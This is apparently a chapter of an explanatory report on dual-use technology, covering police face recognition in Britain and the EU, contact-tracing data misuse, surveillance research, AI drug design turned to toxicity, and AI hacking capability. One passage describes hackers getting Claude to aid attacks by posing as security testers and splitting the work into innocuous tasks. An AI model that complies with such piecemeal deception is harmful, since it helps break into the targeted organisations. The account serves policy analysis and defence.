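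These countries also differ in their courts, press and politics, so it is hard to credit the results to the rules and designs alone. Officials in a one-party state had less to fear from judges than Singapore's police did, and Singapore's ministers had to answer an opposition leader in Parliament. The tools also had different purposes. Governments could use exposure notification only to advise people to stay at home, so it was of little use for enforcing quarantine.

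Germany allows a fairer comparison because it used two designs under the same laws. Its official app, the Corona-Warn-App, ran on the Apple and Google system. Many restaurants and bars also used Luca, a private check-in app that stored visitors' encrypted contact details. A health office and the venue both had to agree before anyone could read them, and the law allowed their use only for tracing infections. In November 2021 a man in Mainz fell to his death after leaving a restaurant. Police persuaded the local health office to obtain the Luca data and contacted 21 possible witnesses, according to DW's *German police under fire for misuse of COVID app* (2022). Prosecutors later admitted there had been no legal basis for this.

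Luca was covered by a stricter law than TraceTogether, with no exception even for murder, but police still got the data because a health office could unlock it. They could not have got a list of the restaurant's guests from the Corona-Warn-App's server. But Luca's names had also been useful to health offices, which in Bavaria requested more than 15,000 people's contact details in some weeks, according to the Bavarian government's *Bayern setzt künftig auf anonymisierte Corona-Kontaktverfolgung* (2022). In January 2022, two weeks after the Mainz case made national news, Bavaria decided to let its Luca contract expire and rely on the Corona-Warn-App. But the reason it gave was that the Omicron variant was spreading too fast for health offices to trace people individually.

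## Live face recognition in Britain and the European Union

Police in Britain and the EU can buy much the same cameras and software for live face recognition, but they work under different rules. This is nearly the reverse of the German contact-tracing case, in which two designs ran under the same laws. British police forces largely decide for themselves how to use live face recognition, within general privacy law and national guidance. The EU bans most police use of it and lists the exceptions.

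### How a watchlist works and grows

Immigration Enforcement, the part of Britain's interior ministry (the Home Office) that finds and removes people with no right to stay, borrowed its equipment and much of its procedure from the police. Immigration Enforcement's *Live Facial Recognition Policy Document* (2025) describes how a deployment works:

1. Officers choose photos for a watchlist, which is the gallery for that deployment.
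2. A camera films everyone who walks through a chosen area.
3. The software compares each face with the watchlist and raises an alert if a similarity score passes the threshold.
4. An officer compares the two pictures and decides whether to approach the person.

Police then delete the faces that matched nobody. On Merseyside this takes 0.2 seconds, according to *Merseyside Police introducing Live Facial Recognition* (Booth, 2025).

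Live face recognition runs a one-to-many search on each passer-by, as American boarding gates do on each passenger. The gate searches a gallery drawn from the flight's passenger list, but on the street the police choose who is on the watchlist. Because the watchlist is a file, the police can add people to it without changing the cameras.

Greater Manchester Police's *Live Facial Recognition Register of Deployments* (2026) shows how quickly a watchlist can grow. On 8 December 2025 the force used a list of 2,823 people in Manchester city centre. Four days later it used a list of 9,233 there. The next day, at a shopping precinct, the list had 2,734 people. By late March 2026 it had reached 13,837 in Bolton, and a shopper walking past the cameras would have had no way to notice the change.

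The register covers 56 deployments up to early July 2026. They fall into two groups by the length of the list.

| | Lists of 2,700 to 3,100 | Lists of 8,700 to 13,800 |
|---|---|---|
| Deployments | 14 | 42 |
| Faces seen | 178,921 | 498,842 |
| Alerts per 100,000 faces | 24 | 44 |
| Arrests per 100,000 faces | 11 | 11 |
| Other outcomes per 100,000 faces | 4 | 23 |

The police got nearly twice as many alerts per face with longer lists, but no more arrests. Almost all the extra alerts led to what the force calls an "other" outcome. Many of the new names were probably people the police wanted to check on rather than arrest, but the force doesn't explain whom it added, and the comparison isn't controlled because crowds differ from place to place. Police elsewhere do use the technology this way. At the 2026 Notting Hill Carnival in London, they stopped 86 registered sex offenders and arrested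 seven of them for breaching their conditions, according to the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026).

Many people would want police to check on sex offenders at a carnival, but supervising people is a different job from catching fugitives, and a force can take it on by adding names to its watchlist. In Manchester, officers confirmed only two false alerts out of 263, so errors were not the main problem there, although a longer list gives the software more chances to make them.

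### The Bridges ruling

Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, came within range of South Wales Police's cameras while Christmas shopping in Cardiff in 2017, and again at a protest outside an arms fair in 2018. He sued with the help of Liberty, a human rights group. In August 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that the force had violated his right to private life under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. The court in The Hague had applied the same article to SyRI six months earlier.

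Under Article 8, an intrusion must have a legal basis clear enough to prevent arbitrary use. The judges found that individual officers had too much discretion over who went on a watchlist and where cameras were placed, which they called the "who question" and the "where question". The force's policies allowed it to list almost anyone of interest, including people about whom it merely wanted intelligence, and did not set out what would justify choosing one location over another. The court also found that the force had done an inadequate privacy assessment and had not properly checked the software for bias by race or sex.

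The force did win on one point, proportionality. The judges thought the cameras' effect on Bridges was negligible, and that a negligible effect doesn't become weightier when many other people experience it too. This is reasonable if the police really delete each face within a second, but it would be a poor rule for a system that kept the scans, for the reason the US Supreme Court gave about Carpenter's phone records.

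Under the ruling, police forces could close both gaps by writing better policies, without an Act of Parliament. Forces paused live deployments for nearly two years, according to *The rise of facial recognition policing* by Liberty's journalism unit, Liberty Investigates. In 2022 the College of Policing, which sets national guidance, told forces to define who could be on a list and where cameras could go. Officers now have to follow a written policy, but their own force writes it and can change it.

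### Deployments and the planned law

South Wales Police's lists in the Bridges case had 400 to 800 people on them, and few other forces used the technology then. By mid-2026 at least 14 forces in England and Wales had used it, according to Statewatch's *England* (2026). The Home Office had paid for ten camera vans and promised 40 more, enough for at least one per force.

Forces also lend each other equipment. Bedfordshire's vans have been used in Peterborough, which Cambridgeshire polices. Avon and Somerset Police (2026) planned to use South Wales Police's equipment and expertise for their first deployment, in Bath on 25 November. A force can therefore try the technology before buying it.

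Merseyside Police first deployed live face recognition in Liverpool on 15 December 2025, with one alert and no arrests, according to The Guide Liverpool's *Merseyside Police deploy live facial recognition in Liverpool City Centre*. The force's watchlist can include people who are wanted for serious offences, are subject to court orders, or pose a risk to themselves or others. In February the police used the cameras at a football match between Everton and Manchester United, according to Big Brother Watch's *Police to scan football fans’ faces in Liverpool using live facial recognition* (2026). Crow's Nest reports that a further deployment in Liverpool in November was to use Home Office money.

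The Metropolitan Police went further by fixing cameras to lampposts in Croydon, south London. In a six-month pilot, more than 470,000 people passed the cameras and police made 173 arrests, according to SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026). The force planned similar cameras for the West End and Soho by the end of 2026. In May, it used live face recognition in a protest operation for the first time, near a march organized by the far-right activist Tommy Robinson.

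The police case rests mainly on these arrests, which in Croydon included suspects wanted for rape and kidnap. The Met reported only one false alert in Croydon, where officers made about one arrest for every 2,700 people who passed. The rate was one for every 8,900 faces in Manchester, and one for every 18,800 in Essex, based on 2024 and 2025 totals that Statewatch quotes from The Guardian. Even the Essex rate might seem good to a police chief, because checking a face costs very little and an officer on foot would recognize hardly any wanted strangers. Neil Basu, a former head of counter-terrorism policing, defends the technology on the grounds that a human officer makes the final decision.

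The Home Office also points out that crime in Croydon fell by 10.5 percent from the previous year. That is weak evidence on its own that the cameras reduced crime, since crime may also have fallen in similar places without them.

Liberty's *Facial Recognition* argues that walking past a live face recognition camera is like showing your ID at a checkpoint. Liberty wants the police to use the technology only to find missing people and certain victims of crime, prevent an imminent threat to someone's safety, or look for suspects in serious crimes. Someone independent would have to approve each use, and the police would have to give the public 14 days' notice. Liberty's investigators found that at least six forces had put children as young as 12 on watchlists, sometimes without recording why.

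Fixing the software's errors would address few of these objections. Even if the cameras correctly identified everyone on the list, the police would still decide who was on it. Statewatch similarly argues that bias may become a less persuasive objection as the technology improves.

The government opened a consultation on the law in late 2025 and promised legislation in May 2026. On 4 November it announced that the law would require police use to be proportionate and "intelligence led", meaning that officers could use the cameras only when they believed wanted people could be in the area. A new watchdog would oversee the police and could seek a court injunction against a force that broke the rules. A legal code of practice would set further standards.

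An outside body with access to the courts would be a real improvement on police forces supervising themselves. But the test for using the cameras may exclude very little. In a busy city centre, an officer with a watchlist of 9,000 names can nearly always believe that someone on it could be nearby, and a longer list makes that belief easier to justify. Much will depend on whether Parliament limits the watchlists itself or leaves the limits to the code.

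### Phones, council cameras and stored photos

The Met announced that 100 officers were trying out face recognition on their phones, and Big Brother Watch (2026), a privacy campaign group, responded on 20 November 2026. An officer photographs one person to identify them, much as American immigration agents do with Mobile Fortify. Merseyside Police had earlier put such software on 125 officers' phones, according to Liberty Investigates' *Police expand use of facial recognition apps*. The force said officers used it only after other reasonable methods of identification had failed.

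People in Britain generally don't have to tell the police who they are unless officers suspect an offence. Big Brother Watch argues that the app removes this protection in practice, because an officer can identify a person from their face. The group also found that black and Asian people accounted for almost a quarter of the scans in South Wales but only 7 percent of the population. The gap is worrying, though part of it could come from where officers used the app, since Cardiff is more diverse than the surrounding area.

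Local councils are acquiring the technology too. Liberty Investigates' *Councils are using facial recognition technology in CCTV cameras* (2026) reports that North Tyneside and Preston each run more than 100 cameras with face recognition, partly to deal with anti-social behaviour. Manufacturers build face recognition into cameras alongside other functions, and buyers choose which to switch on. Some councils own such cameras but have not used that function, so they could start scanning faces without buying anything.

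Searches of recorded images have also grown. Police searches for faces in the national police database rose from 138,720 in 2023 to 252,798 in 2024, according to Liberty Investigates' *Live facial recognition cameras may become ‘commonplace’ as police use soars*. Police also had more than a thousand face searches run on the passport database over two years, which officials described as "not controversial". The Home Office says it allows such searches only for recorded images, according to Computing's *UK police use passport, immigration photos in facial recognition without public disclosure*. If it changed that policy, passport photos would be available for live searches too.

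### Immigration enforcement after Holyhead

Britain and Ireland let people travel between them with few border checks, so someone deported from Britain can try to return through Holyhead, a Welsh port with ferries from Dublin. The Irish Times' *Facial recognition technology to be trialled on passengers at Holyhead* (2026) reports that Immigration Enforcement scanned more than 7,500 faces there over six days in November 2025. Biometric Update's *UK live facial recognition trial on again at Holyhead for immigration enforcement* reports one arrest and no false alerts. Officers returned in February 2026.

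In its first policy, Immigration Enforcement wrote that the people it sought were "currently" those returning in breach of a deportation order. It widened the definition twice in a year.

| Policy | Who can be on the watchlist |
|---|---|
| October 2025 | People returning in breach of a deportation order |
| February 2026 | Also people wanted on a warrant for an immigration crime |
| October 2026 | Also people sought for administrative immigration enforcement |

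The second row comes from Immigration Enforcement's *Live Facial Recognition Policy Document* (2026). The Dispute Index's *Home Office defends immigration facial recognition; groups object* (2026) summarizes the third version. The last change is the largest because it takes the system beyond criminal law. Harkness's *Britain’s facial recognition drive is turning sinister* (2026) reports that cameras in public places and transport hubs will scan for people who have overstayed their visas. The Home Office was also considering using the system at public events, according to IBTimes UK's *UK Home Office Plans Facial Recognition Rollout To Target Unlawful Re-Entry* (2026).

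Each version has a good argument behind it. A deportation order is a formal decision, and a port is an obvious place to enforce it. If the cameras are already there, it is reasonable to add people wanted on warrants. A government entitled to remove overstayers may ask why it should search for them less efficiently. The October policy also requires a specific justification for each deployment and forbids enforcement action based on an alert alone.

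When searches move from ports to railway stations, they affect commuters instead of people crossing a border. Mistakes in the records also matter more on the wider list. The3million, which represents EU citizens in Britain, points to past errors in digital visa records and warns that the same databases could cause officers to stop people who are in the country lawfully. This could happen even if the software matched the person's face correctly.

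No new Act of Parliament authorized any of this. Immigration Enforcement's *IE LFR Legal Mandate 2.0* relies on powers the agency considers implied by the Immigration Act 1971. The agency has now answered the "who question" from Bridges in writing, but it can revise that answer whenever it wants a longer list. Harkness found that several of the documents had disappeared from the government's website on 5 November, a day after newspapers reported the plan. The government's announcement of the new police law, also on 4 November, doesn't mention immigration enforcement.

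### Article 5 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act became law in 2024, and its bans have applied since 2 February 2025. Article 5(1)(h) forbids the police to use "real-time" remote biometric identification in publicly accessible places. This covers live face recognition in streets, shops and stations. The police may use it only when strictly necessary for one of three aims:

- a targeted search for victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation, or for missing people
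- preventing a specific, substantial and imminent threat to someone's life or safety, or a genuine and present or foreseeable threat of a terrorist attack
- locating or identifying a suspect in one of 16 listed kinds of crime, such as murder, rape and armed robbery, if the country's law sets a maximum sentence of at least four years

Before police can use any of these exceptions, their member state has to pass a law allowing it. The state can choose to allow less than the Act does, or nothing at all. The police then need permission from a judge or an independent administrative authority. In an urgent case they can start without it, but they must request it within 24 hours. If the judge or authority refuses, they must stop at once and delete everything they collected. They also have to assess the effect on people's rights beforehand, register the system and report each use to regulators.

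These rules answer both questions raised in Bridges. Under Article 5, police in Manchester would not be able to use live face recognition to scan a shopping street for a general list of 9,000 people, look for a shoplifter or check on a registered offender. Liberty wants Britain to adopt a similar model and extend it to phones and recorded footage, which Article 5 treats differently.

The EU's ban on live face recognition by the police is use-based, so it covers using these systems but not making, selling or owning them. Most other bans in Article 5 go further. For example, the Act forbids companies to sell or use AI systems that build face databases by indiscriminately collecting pictures from the internet or security cameras. That is a capability control, because it is meant to keep such databases from existing.

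### Recorded footage and borders

Suppose cameras film a demonstration on Saturday and the police search the recording for faces on Monday. The ban in Article 5(1)(h) covers only "real-time" searches, so the Act allows this one under its conditions for high-risk uses. The police may not search indiscriminately, without any link to a crime or a missing person. When they search for a suspect, they generally need authorization from a judicial or administrative authority, which they can request up to 48 hours after the search. They don't need authorization for the first identification of a potential suspect from evidence directly linked to the crime.

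These conditions are weaker than those for live searches, and they don't apply yet. The EU planned to apply the high-risk rules from August 2026, but its negotiators agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for this type of system. Until then, police searches of recordings depend on national law and the EU's data protection rules for the police.

The distinction between live and later searches makes some sense, because a live search lets officers stop someone on the spot and could discourage people from going out to protest at all. But searching a recording later can reveal just as much about who attended, and people who know the police can do this may also stay at home.

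Border control areas also fall outside the ban, because the Act doesn't count them as publicly accessible. A search for overstayers at a railway station might fall outside it too, because the Act defines law enforcement in terms of crime and threats to public security, and a purely administrative immigration check may involve neither. Data protection law would still apply and could well prevent the search. But it would be odd if Article 5 stopped police from scanning faces at a station to find a burglar but didn't stop immigration officers from doing the same to find someone with an expired visa.

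National governments can set stricter limits than the Act does. Ireland has a partial opt-out from the Act's rules on police use, but its government has promised to limit live recognition to emergencies such as terrorism and missing persons cases, according to The Detail's *Irish officials warned before mass facial recognition scans on Dublin–Holyhead route*.

### Hungary's law on banned assemblies

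In March 2025, six weeks after the EU's ban took effect, Hungary's parliament passed a law that tested it. The law prohibited assemblies that broke the country's restrictions on showing homosexuality to children, and its obvious target was the annual Budapest Pride march. People who attended a banned assembly could be fined up to 200,000 forints (about €500), and the police could use face recognition to identify them.

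A state forensic institute in Hungary could already compare a picture from the police with a national register of photos from identity cards, passports and driving licences. The government had collected those photos to issue documents. To extend their use, it only had to allow searches for a new and very minor kind of offence.

Attending a banned march fits none of the exceptions in Article 5, so using live recognition against the marchers would have been illegal. But it was less clear whether the Hungarian system counted as live, since an officer had to send a picture to the institute. Civil rights groups, including the Hungarian Civil Liberties Union, argued that it could return results fast enough to count. The Act partly supports their argument, because its definition of "real-time" includes short delays so that police can't avoid the ban by waiting a few minutes. A search the next day,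 however, would probably fall outside the ban, and the high-risk rules on later searches were not yet in force.

The European Commission said it was examining the law. The Act's provisions on penalties did not apply until August 2025, after the march. Budapest's mayor, Gergely Karácsony, declared Pride a municipal event to get around the ban. The police banned it anyway and put up extra cameras along the route. On 28 June 2025 more than 100,000 people marched in the largest Pride in the city's history.

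In July the police announced that they would not take action against those who attended. Prosecutors charged Karácsony, the mayor, in January 2026 over his role in organizing the march, but they didn't need face recognition to identify him. Viktor Orbán, whose government had passed the law, lost the election in April, and his successor inherited the cameras and the photo register.

The marchers avoided fines, but Article 5 had little to do with it. No EU body stopped the police from using the system. Fining 100,000 people would have been slow, and unpopular less than a year before an election, so the size of the crowd may have protected the marchers more than the law did. It would have been much easier to punish 300 people marching in a small town. Article 5 did at least give marchers an argument in court against a fine based on a live search.

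### Whether the exceptions need the same infrastructure

To find one kidnapped child with live face recognition, the police have to scan every face that passes. They can't wait until a child disappears to buy cameras, connect them to a control room and train operators. A government that wants to use the exception for urgent searches therefore has to build the system beforehand and keep it working, although it expects to have a lawful reason to use it only occasionally.

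The other exceptions differ in how much equipment they require. Police looking for a murder suspect who visits a particular market every week could borrow a van for the day, as British forces do. Preventing an imminent attack somewhere in a city would take a large network of fixed cameras. A live search under Article 5 doesn't need a national photo database, because the watchlist could be a single picture of the missing child.

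But governments keep such databases for other reasons, including issuing identity documents and searching recordings later. A country could therefore have a camera network for emergencies and a photo register for passports, each with a lawful purpose. Together they would give the police most of what they need to identify anyone in the street, which the EU wanted to prevent. The remaining obstacles would be the law and the judge who has to approve each search.

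Those obstacles are still worth having. Under the EU's rules the police can't scan shoppers every week, so officers and the public have less chance to get used to it. In most cases a judge also sees the request before the search, whereas in Manchester the police force approves its own requests. But if a country wants to use the exceptions quickly and across a whole city, it needs much of the same infrastructure as routine scanning. It could reduce the danger by relying on a few vans and keeping its fixed cameras unable to search for faces, but then it would sometimes find a missing child too late.

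## Computer vision, drug design and software testing as dual-use AI

Police can scan a shopping street for wanted faces only because researchers worked out how software could find a face in a video and compare it with another. If a government deleted its photo register and took down its cameras, people could still download the software. AI that designs drugs or finds flaws in computer programs raises the same problem. Much of the research behind all three had aims that few people would object to, but someone can use the results to cause harm without collecting new records about anyone.

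### Computer vision papers and surveillance patents

Computer vision is the branch of AI that extracts information from pictures and video. *The Surveillance AI Pipeline* (Kalluri, Agnew and colleagues, 2023) studies how much of this work feeds into surveillance, using more than 19,000 papers presented at the field's leading conference between 1990 and 2020 and more than 23,000 patents that cited them. *Nature* published a later version in 2025.

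Six team members, some from computer vision and some from other fields, read 100 of the papers and 100 of the patents line by line. They sorted these documents by the kind of data each technique extracted.

| What the technique targets | Documents out of 200 |
|---|---|
| Human bodies | 74 |
| Body parts, most often faces | 62 |
| Places people use, such as homes, offices and roads | 34 |
| Other traces of people, such as their preferences | 6 |
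| Unspecified "images" or "objects" | 22 |
| Only non-human things | 2 |

The first two rows make up 68 percent of the documents. The preprint also reports that 90 percent concerned data about people, but the first four rows add up to 88 percent. The published version gives 90 percent of papers and 86 percent of patents, according to a Nature Asia summary.

The team then searched all the patents by computer for words that suggest surveillance. In the 1990s, half of the papers cited in any patent were cited in at least one containing such words (a "surveillance patent"). In the 2010s, the share was 79 percent. The number of papers cited in patents also grew, from 664 to 2,327, so the number cited in surveillance patents rose from about 330 to about 1,840.

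A patent is weak evidence of use, because many patented inventions never reach a customer. Applicants also have a reason to list every application they can think of, so a word search may count a patent that mentions security cameras once in a long list. Some techniques that detect people are not surveillance in the ordinary sense, such as those that let a car brake for pedestrians. Kalluri and colleagues define surveillance broadly enough to include any gathering of data that someone could connect to other people. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, treats surveillance as one segment of computer vision and points out that companies often use the same algorithms for harmless jobs such as tagging people in photos.

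The 68 percent is therefore not the share of computer vision that serves spying. The study is better evidence that the harmless part of the field is hard to separate from the rest. In 69 percent of the subfields it examined, most of the papers with patents had contributed to surveillance patents. The word "objects" in papers also tends to include people. One paper on classifying objects lists "person" and "person sitting" among the categories in the tiny print of its first figure but never mentions humans in its text, so a reviewer who read only the text would see nothing to question.

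The study argues that its findings can't be blamed on bad actors misusing innocent work, because they are based on the documents' own wording. This argument is good for patents that openly name surveillance but weaker for the papers, because a patent that someone else wrote years later doesn't show what the researchers behind a paper intended.

A researcher who objects can refuse to continue, but that means giving up the useful work too. Joseph Redmon, who created the popular object detector YOLO, announced in February 2020 that he had stopped computer vision research because of its military uses and the harm to privacy. Other programmers released the next version of YOLO two months later.

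### Police contracts and commercial software in China

The economists Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2022) measured products instead of patents in *Data-intensive Innovation and the State*, a study of Chinese companies that make face recognition software. When such a company works for the police, it can gain access to street video that no private business could collect. They wanted to know whether this also helped the company make products for shops and other private customers.

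The economists identified 7,837 face recognition companies and matched them with government contracts from 2013 to 2019. They then counted the software that each company registered with the government before and after its first police contract. Such a contract also brings money and political connections, so they compared two groups of companies with police contracts. One group's contracts, which they called data-rich, came from areas with more surveillance cameras per person than the median. The other group's came from areas with fewer.

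Over three years, a data-rich contract led to about 1.9 more commercial products than a data-poor one, a 20 percent increase over the level before the contract. It also led to 2.9 more products for government, a 52 percent increase. Firms with the two types of contract had released software at similar rates beforehand, which makes it more likely that the contracts caused the difference.

The estimates have two weak points. The economists inferred a company's access to data from the number of local cameras, without seeing what the police handed over. They also used a neural network to sort products by customer, and its median accuracy was only 72 percent, so some government products may have been counted as commercial. The results still held when they kept only the products the network classified with more confidence.

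Their explanation is that data, unlike an engineer's time, can be shared between products. An engineer who spends a day on police software can't spend that day on software for shops, but a million face images, or an algorithm trained on them, can be used for both. Harvard Magazine's *Authoritarian Regimes’ AI Innovation Advantage* (2022) quotes Yang as calling this "algorithm spillover".

This is a problem for purpose limitation. As Beraja and colleagues note, a ban on reusing government data would make little difference if the company could still reuse the algorithm it had trained on them. Regulators can sometimes make a company delete the algorithm too. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission required this of Everalbum, a photo storage company that had developed face recognition algorithms using its customers' photos. But an order like that works only if the company hasn't already sold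 or published the algorithm.

A second study, *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023), examined why the police were buying face recognition. It counted 9,267 protests, public demands and threats reported in the news between 2014 and 2020. When unrest in an area rose by one standard deviation, its police bought about a fifth of a standard deviation more face recognition in the next quarter. They also bought more high-resolution cameras.

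It is harder to tell whether the purchases reduced later unrest, because police buy more where they expect trouble. The economists addressed this problem by using the weather, which affects how likely protests are. In areas whose police had built up one standard deviation more face recognition, protest-friendly weather increased unrest by about a quarter less. Face recognition bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, had no clear effect. The estimate for the police is imprecise, though, and the economists don't believe China's political stability depends mainly on AI.

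Companies that won police contracts after local unrest released about ten more products within two years, an increase of 49 percent. These included commercial products, and the companies became about three times as likely to start exporting. A foreign shop that bought such software to count its customers would have had no say in the police work that helped improve it. The company could have refused the police contract, but it would have lost the data and the income, and a competitor could have accepted it.

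### A drug-design model turned toward toxicity

Drug companies use AI models to propose new molecules and predict their effects in the body. One of them, Collaborations Pharmaceuticals in North Carolina, had a model that normally rewarded molecules for predicted medical benefit and penalized them for predicted toxicity. Its researchers made the model reward toxicity instead for a talk on misuse, which they were preparing for a conference held by a Swiss institute that works on protection against chemical and biological weapons.

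Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues described the result in *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (2022). In less than six hours, the model generated 40,000 molecules that scored above the researchers' threshold. Some were known chemical weapons, and others were new molecules that the software predicted would be more toxic. The researchers wrote that they had not previously thought about this kind of misuse, despite having worked in drug design for years.

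A drug-design model that avoids toxic molecules has to predict which molecules are toxic, and those same predictions can be used to design poisons. Removing that ability would make the model worse at designing safe medicines.

But the output was only a list of predictions, many of which may have been wrong, and the researchers made none of the molecules. To turn a prediction into a weapon, someone would have to work out how to make the substance, obtain government-controlled ingredients, avoid being poisoned, and find a way to spread it. These steps are hard even with money and training. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had qualified chemists and its own production plant, yet struggled to make a good-quality nerve agent for its 1995 attack on the Tokyo subway, which killed more than a dozen people.

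Experts have understood the known molecules for decades. The new ones are more worrying because they wouldn't appear on any list of controlled substances. The Chemical Weapons Convention bans any toxic chemical that someone intends to use as a weapon, listed or not, so in principle it covers even chemicals invented after it was written. But inspectors and customs officers still depend heavily on lists because they can't see what a buyer intends.

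Because the company hadn't published its model, it could refuse harmful requests to use it. The paper suggested that other developers offer such models through an online service, where the owner can see who is using them and cut off a user's access. That would not have stopped a person with the right skills from building something similar with public data and free software.

Biologists and AI companies have since added safeguards at several other points. The Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, left viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of the training data for Evo 2, a DNA model it released in 2025. This made the model worse at dangerous work on those viruses, but also less useful to people studying them for good reasons. Anyone can download Evo 2 and train it further on them, so the gap may not be permanent.

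In May 2025 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, added filters to its most capable model to block help with biological and chemical weapons. The filters can also hinder legitimate scientists, so the company allows exemptions for vetted customers. This lets Anthropic answer the same question differently depending on who asks, which the Arc Institute can't do with a model it has given away.

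Companies that make DNA to order can add a check at the physical stage. Many compare orders with known dangerous sequences and ask who the customer is. In October 2025, researchers led by Microsoft reported in *Science* that AI could alter dangerous proteins enough for their DNA to get past the screening software. Before publishing, they worked with the software's makers on a fix, and the improved software caught about 97 percent of the altered sequences most likely to work. The researchers also gave the sensitive details to a biosecurity organisation that decides who may see them.

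Screening orders probably comes closest to blocking the harmful use while allowing the useful one. A vaccine laboratory can explain why it needs a sequence and then receive it, and its scientists can use whatever AI model they like. But screening protects people only if customers who fail it can't buy from a less careful supplier.

### Why finding a software flaw serves both repair and attack

A software flaw is a mistake that lets an outsider make a program do something its owner didn't intend, such as handing over passwords. A programmer has to find the flaw before fixing it, and may also have to write an exploit, code that takes advantage of the flaw, to convince the program's maintainers that the problem is serious. An attacker has to find the same flaw and needs much the same code.

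Even a security update can help attackers, who can compare the old and new versions of the program to find the flaw, then attack anyone who hasn't installed the update.

An AI company would have difficulty helping only people who are testing their own software. Much of the world's most important software is open source, so anyone may read the code and look for mistakes in it, and attackers can lie about who they are. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers, whom it believed to be working for the Chinese state, had used Claude in attacks on about 30 organisations. They told the model that they were testing defences for a security company, and divided the work into small tasks. Like the systems in the five-system town, each task could seem acceptable on its own, but together the tasks amounted to a break-in.

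### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

If a company can't reliably tell attackers from defenders, it can try to make its model worse at attacking. Moonshot, an AI company in Beijing, did this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it launched in October 2026. The model is open-weight, so anyone can download it and run or change it on their own computers. Moonshot could not withdraw the model after release, so it had to limit the hacking skill beforehand.

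*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot had not set out to build a hacking model, but found that the model's hacking skill grew with more training. The company traced this to security material in the general training data and to security exercises among the model's practice tasks. It removed both and kept the ordinary coding material.

Moonshot then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in real software, including the core of the Linux operating system. The model received the program, its source code and a short hint, and had three attempts to take control of the program. Constantin (2026) gives the scores in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

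| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| K3.1 Pro without the removal | 90.5% |
| K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

The removal doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5 to 19 percent. But without the removal, K3.1 Pro would have scored about 57 points higher than its predecessor, and the removal eliminated fewer than ten of those points. The remaining skill seems to come from general programming ability. Removing more of it would probably have made the model worse at the coding that people wanted it for.

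The change from Kimi K3 was also fast. In July 2026, British and American government testers found K3 well behind American models at hacking. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that K3 scored 32 percent, compared with an average of 76 percent for the top American models. A government that had approved K3 based on that test would have learned very little about the version that followed three months later.

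Moonshot says it aims not to release open models that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). This gives the company a reason to hold something back, but the limit depends on what other models can already do, so it rises whenever any company moves ahead. A fixed limit, such as the most damage that an open model may help an amateur do, would avoid this drift. The GDPR's compatibility test has a similar fixed reference point, because it compares each new use of data with the original purpose. However, companies would find a fixed limit on AI capability much harder to agree on and measure.

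Moonshot also argues that open models help defenders. Organisations can run them on their own computers to check their software, including old programs that security experts rarely look at, without sending private code to another company. An attacker can also run the model on their own computers, and can try to train the missing skill back into it.

In October 2026, China proposed a different way to separate harmful uses from useful ones. Its draft export controls would ban the export of AI technology for creating and altering malicious software but only restrict tools that use AI to find software flaws, AsiaOne reports. This distinction makes sense for specialized products but is harder to apply to a general coding model, which can do both. A company that publishes a model's files for anyone to download also has no list of foreign buyers to check.

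### Early access for defenders

A company that keeps its model on its own servers can decide who gets to use its capabilities first. In April 2026 Anthropic gave a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to about 50 organisations that build or maintain important software, and withheld it from the public. The programme, called Project Glasswing, was meant to let these organisations find and fix flaws in their software before attackers had a model as good. Two months earlier, OpenAI had started a programme that gives people fuller help with security work if they prove their identity.

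Giving defenders early access to a model separates defense from attack better than removing training data does, because defenders can use the model's full skill. But the advantage is temporary, and its value depends on how quickly people fix the flaws they find. Suppose defenders find 100 flaws in a program, and attackers get an equally good model three months later. If the maintainers fix 20 flaws a month, 40 will be left when the attackers start looking. If they fix only five a month, 85 will be left.

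Repairs have been slow so far. Anthropic keeps a public list of software flaws its models have found. On that list, the security company VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed, about 4 percent of the total, and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). Some of the others may be recent reports, and maintainers may have fixed some without anyone updating the list. Still, a small group of volunteers who maintain a free program can't suddenly handle hundreds of reports from a model.

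Large companies can do much more. Microsoft fixed over 1,400 flaws in October 2026, more than in any full year before 2026, and credited language models for the volume, as Krebs on Security reported in *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026). Many of its customers will have received the fixes automatically.

People had recorded more than 100,000 security flaws across the industry in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) reports that VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI, and that attackers still exploit only about 1.4 percent of recorded flaws. Because that percentage has held steady while the total has doubled, attackers are exploiting about twice as many flaws. The steady percentage does suggest that attackers haven't yet gained more from AI than defenders have, though a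 flaw found in October may not be attacked until the following year.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, later announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. The pause also keeps the models from people with good uses for them, including maintainers without early access.

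## General-purpose AI models and the dispute over "any lawful use"

A company can test a model for hacking skill and try to remove some of it, as Moonshot did. The skills a government would need to profile its population are harder to single out because ordinary office work uses the same ones. Officials use general-purpose models to summarize reports, translate messages, search records, and work out whether the "J. Alvarez" in one file is the "Jorge Alvarez" in another. Removing these abilities would leave a model of little use to any office.

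In most of the earlier cases, people had to build or buy something before they could use a system for a new purpose. Immigration agents needed an app to search travel photos while on the street, and the Dutch authorities needed a risk model for SyRI. Each addition gave someone a chance to ask what it was for. But an agency that licenses a general-purpose model to summarize reports already has software that can do many jobs not mentioned in its funding request. To start one of those jobs, the agency needs only the right data and different instructions.

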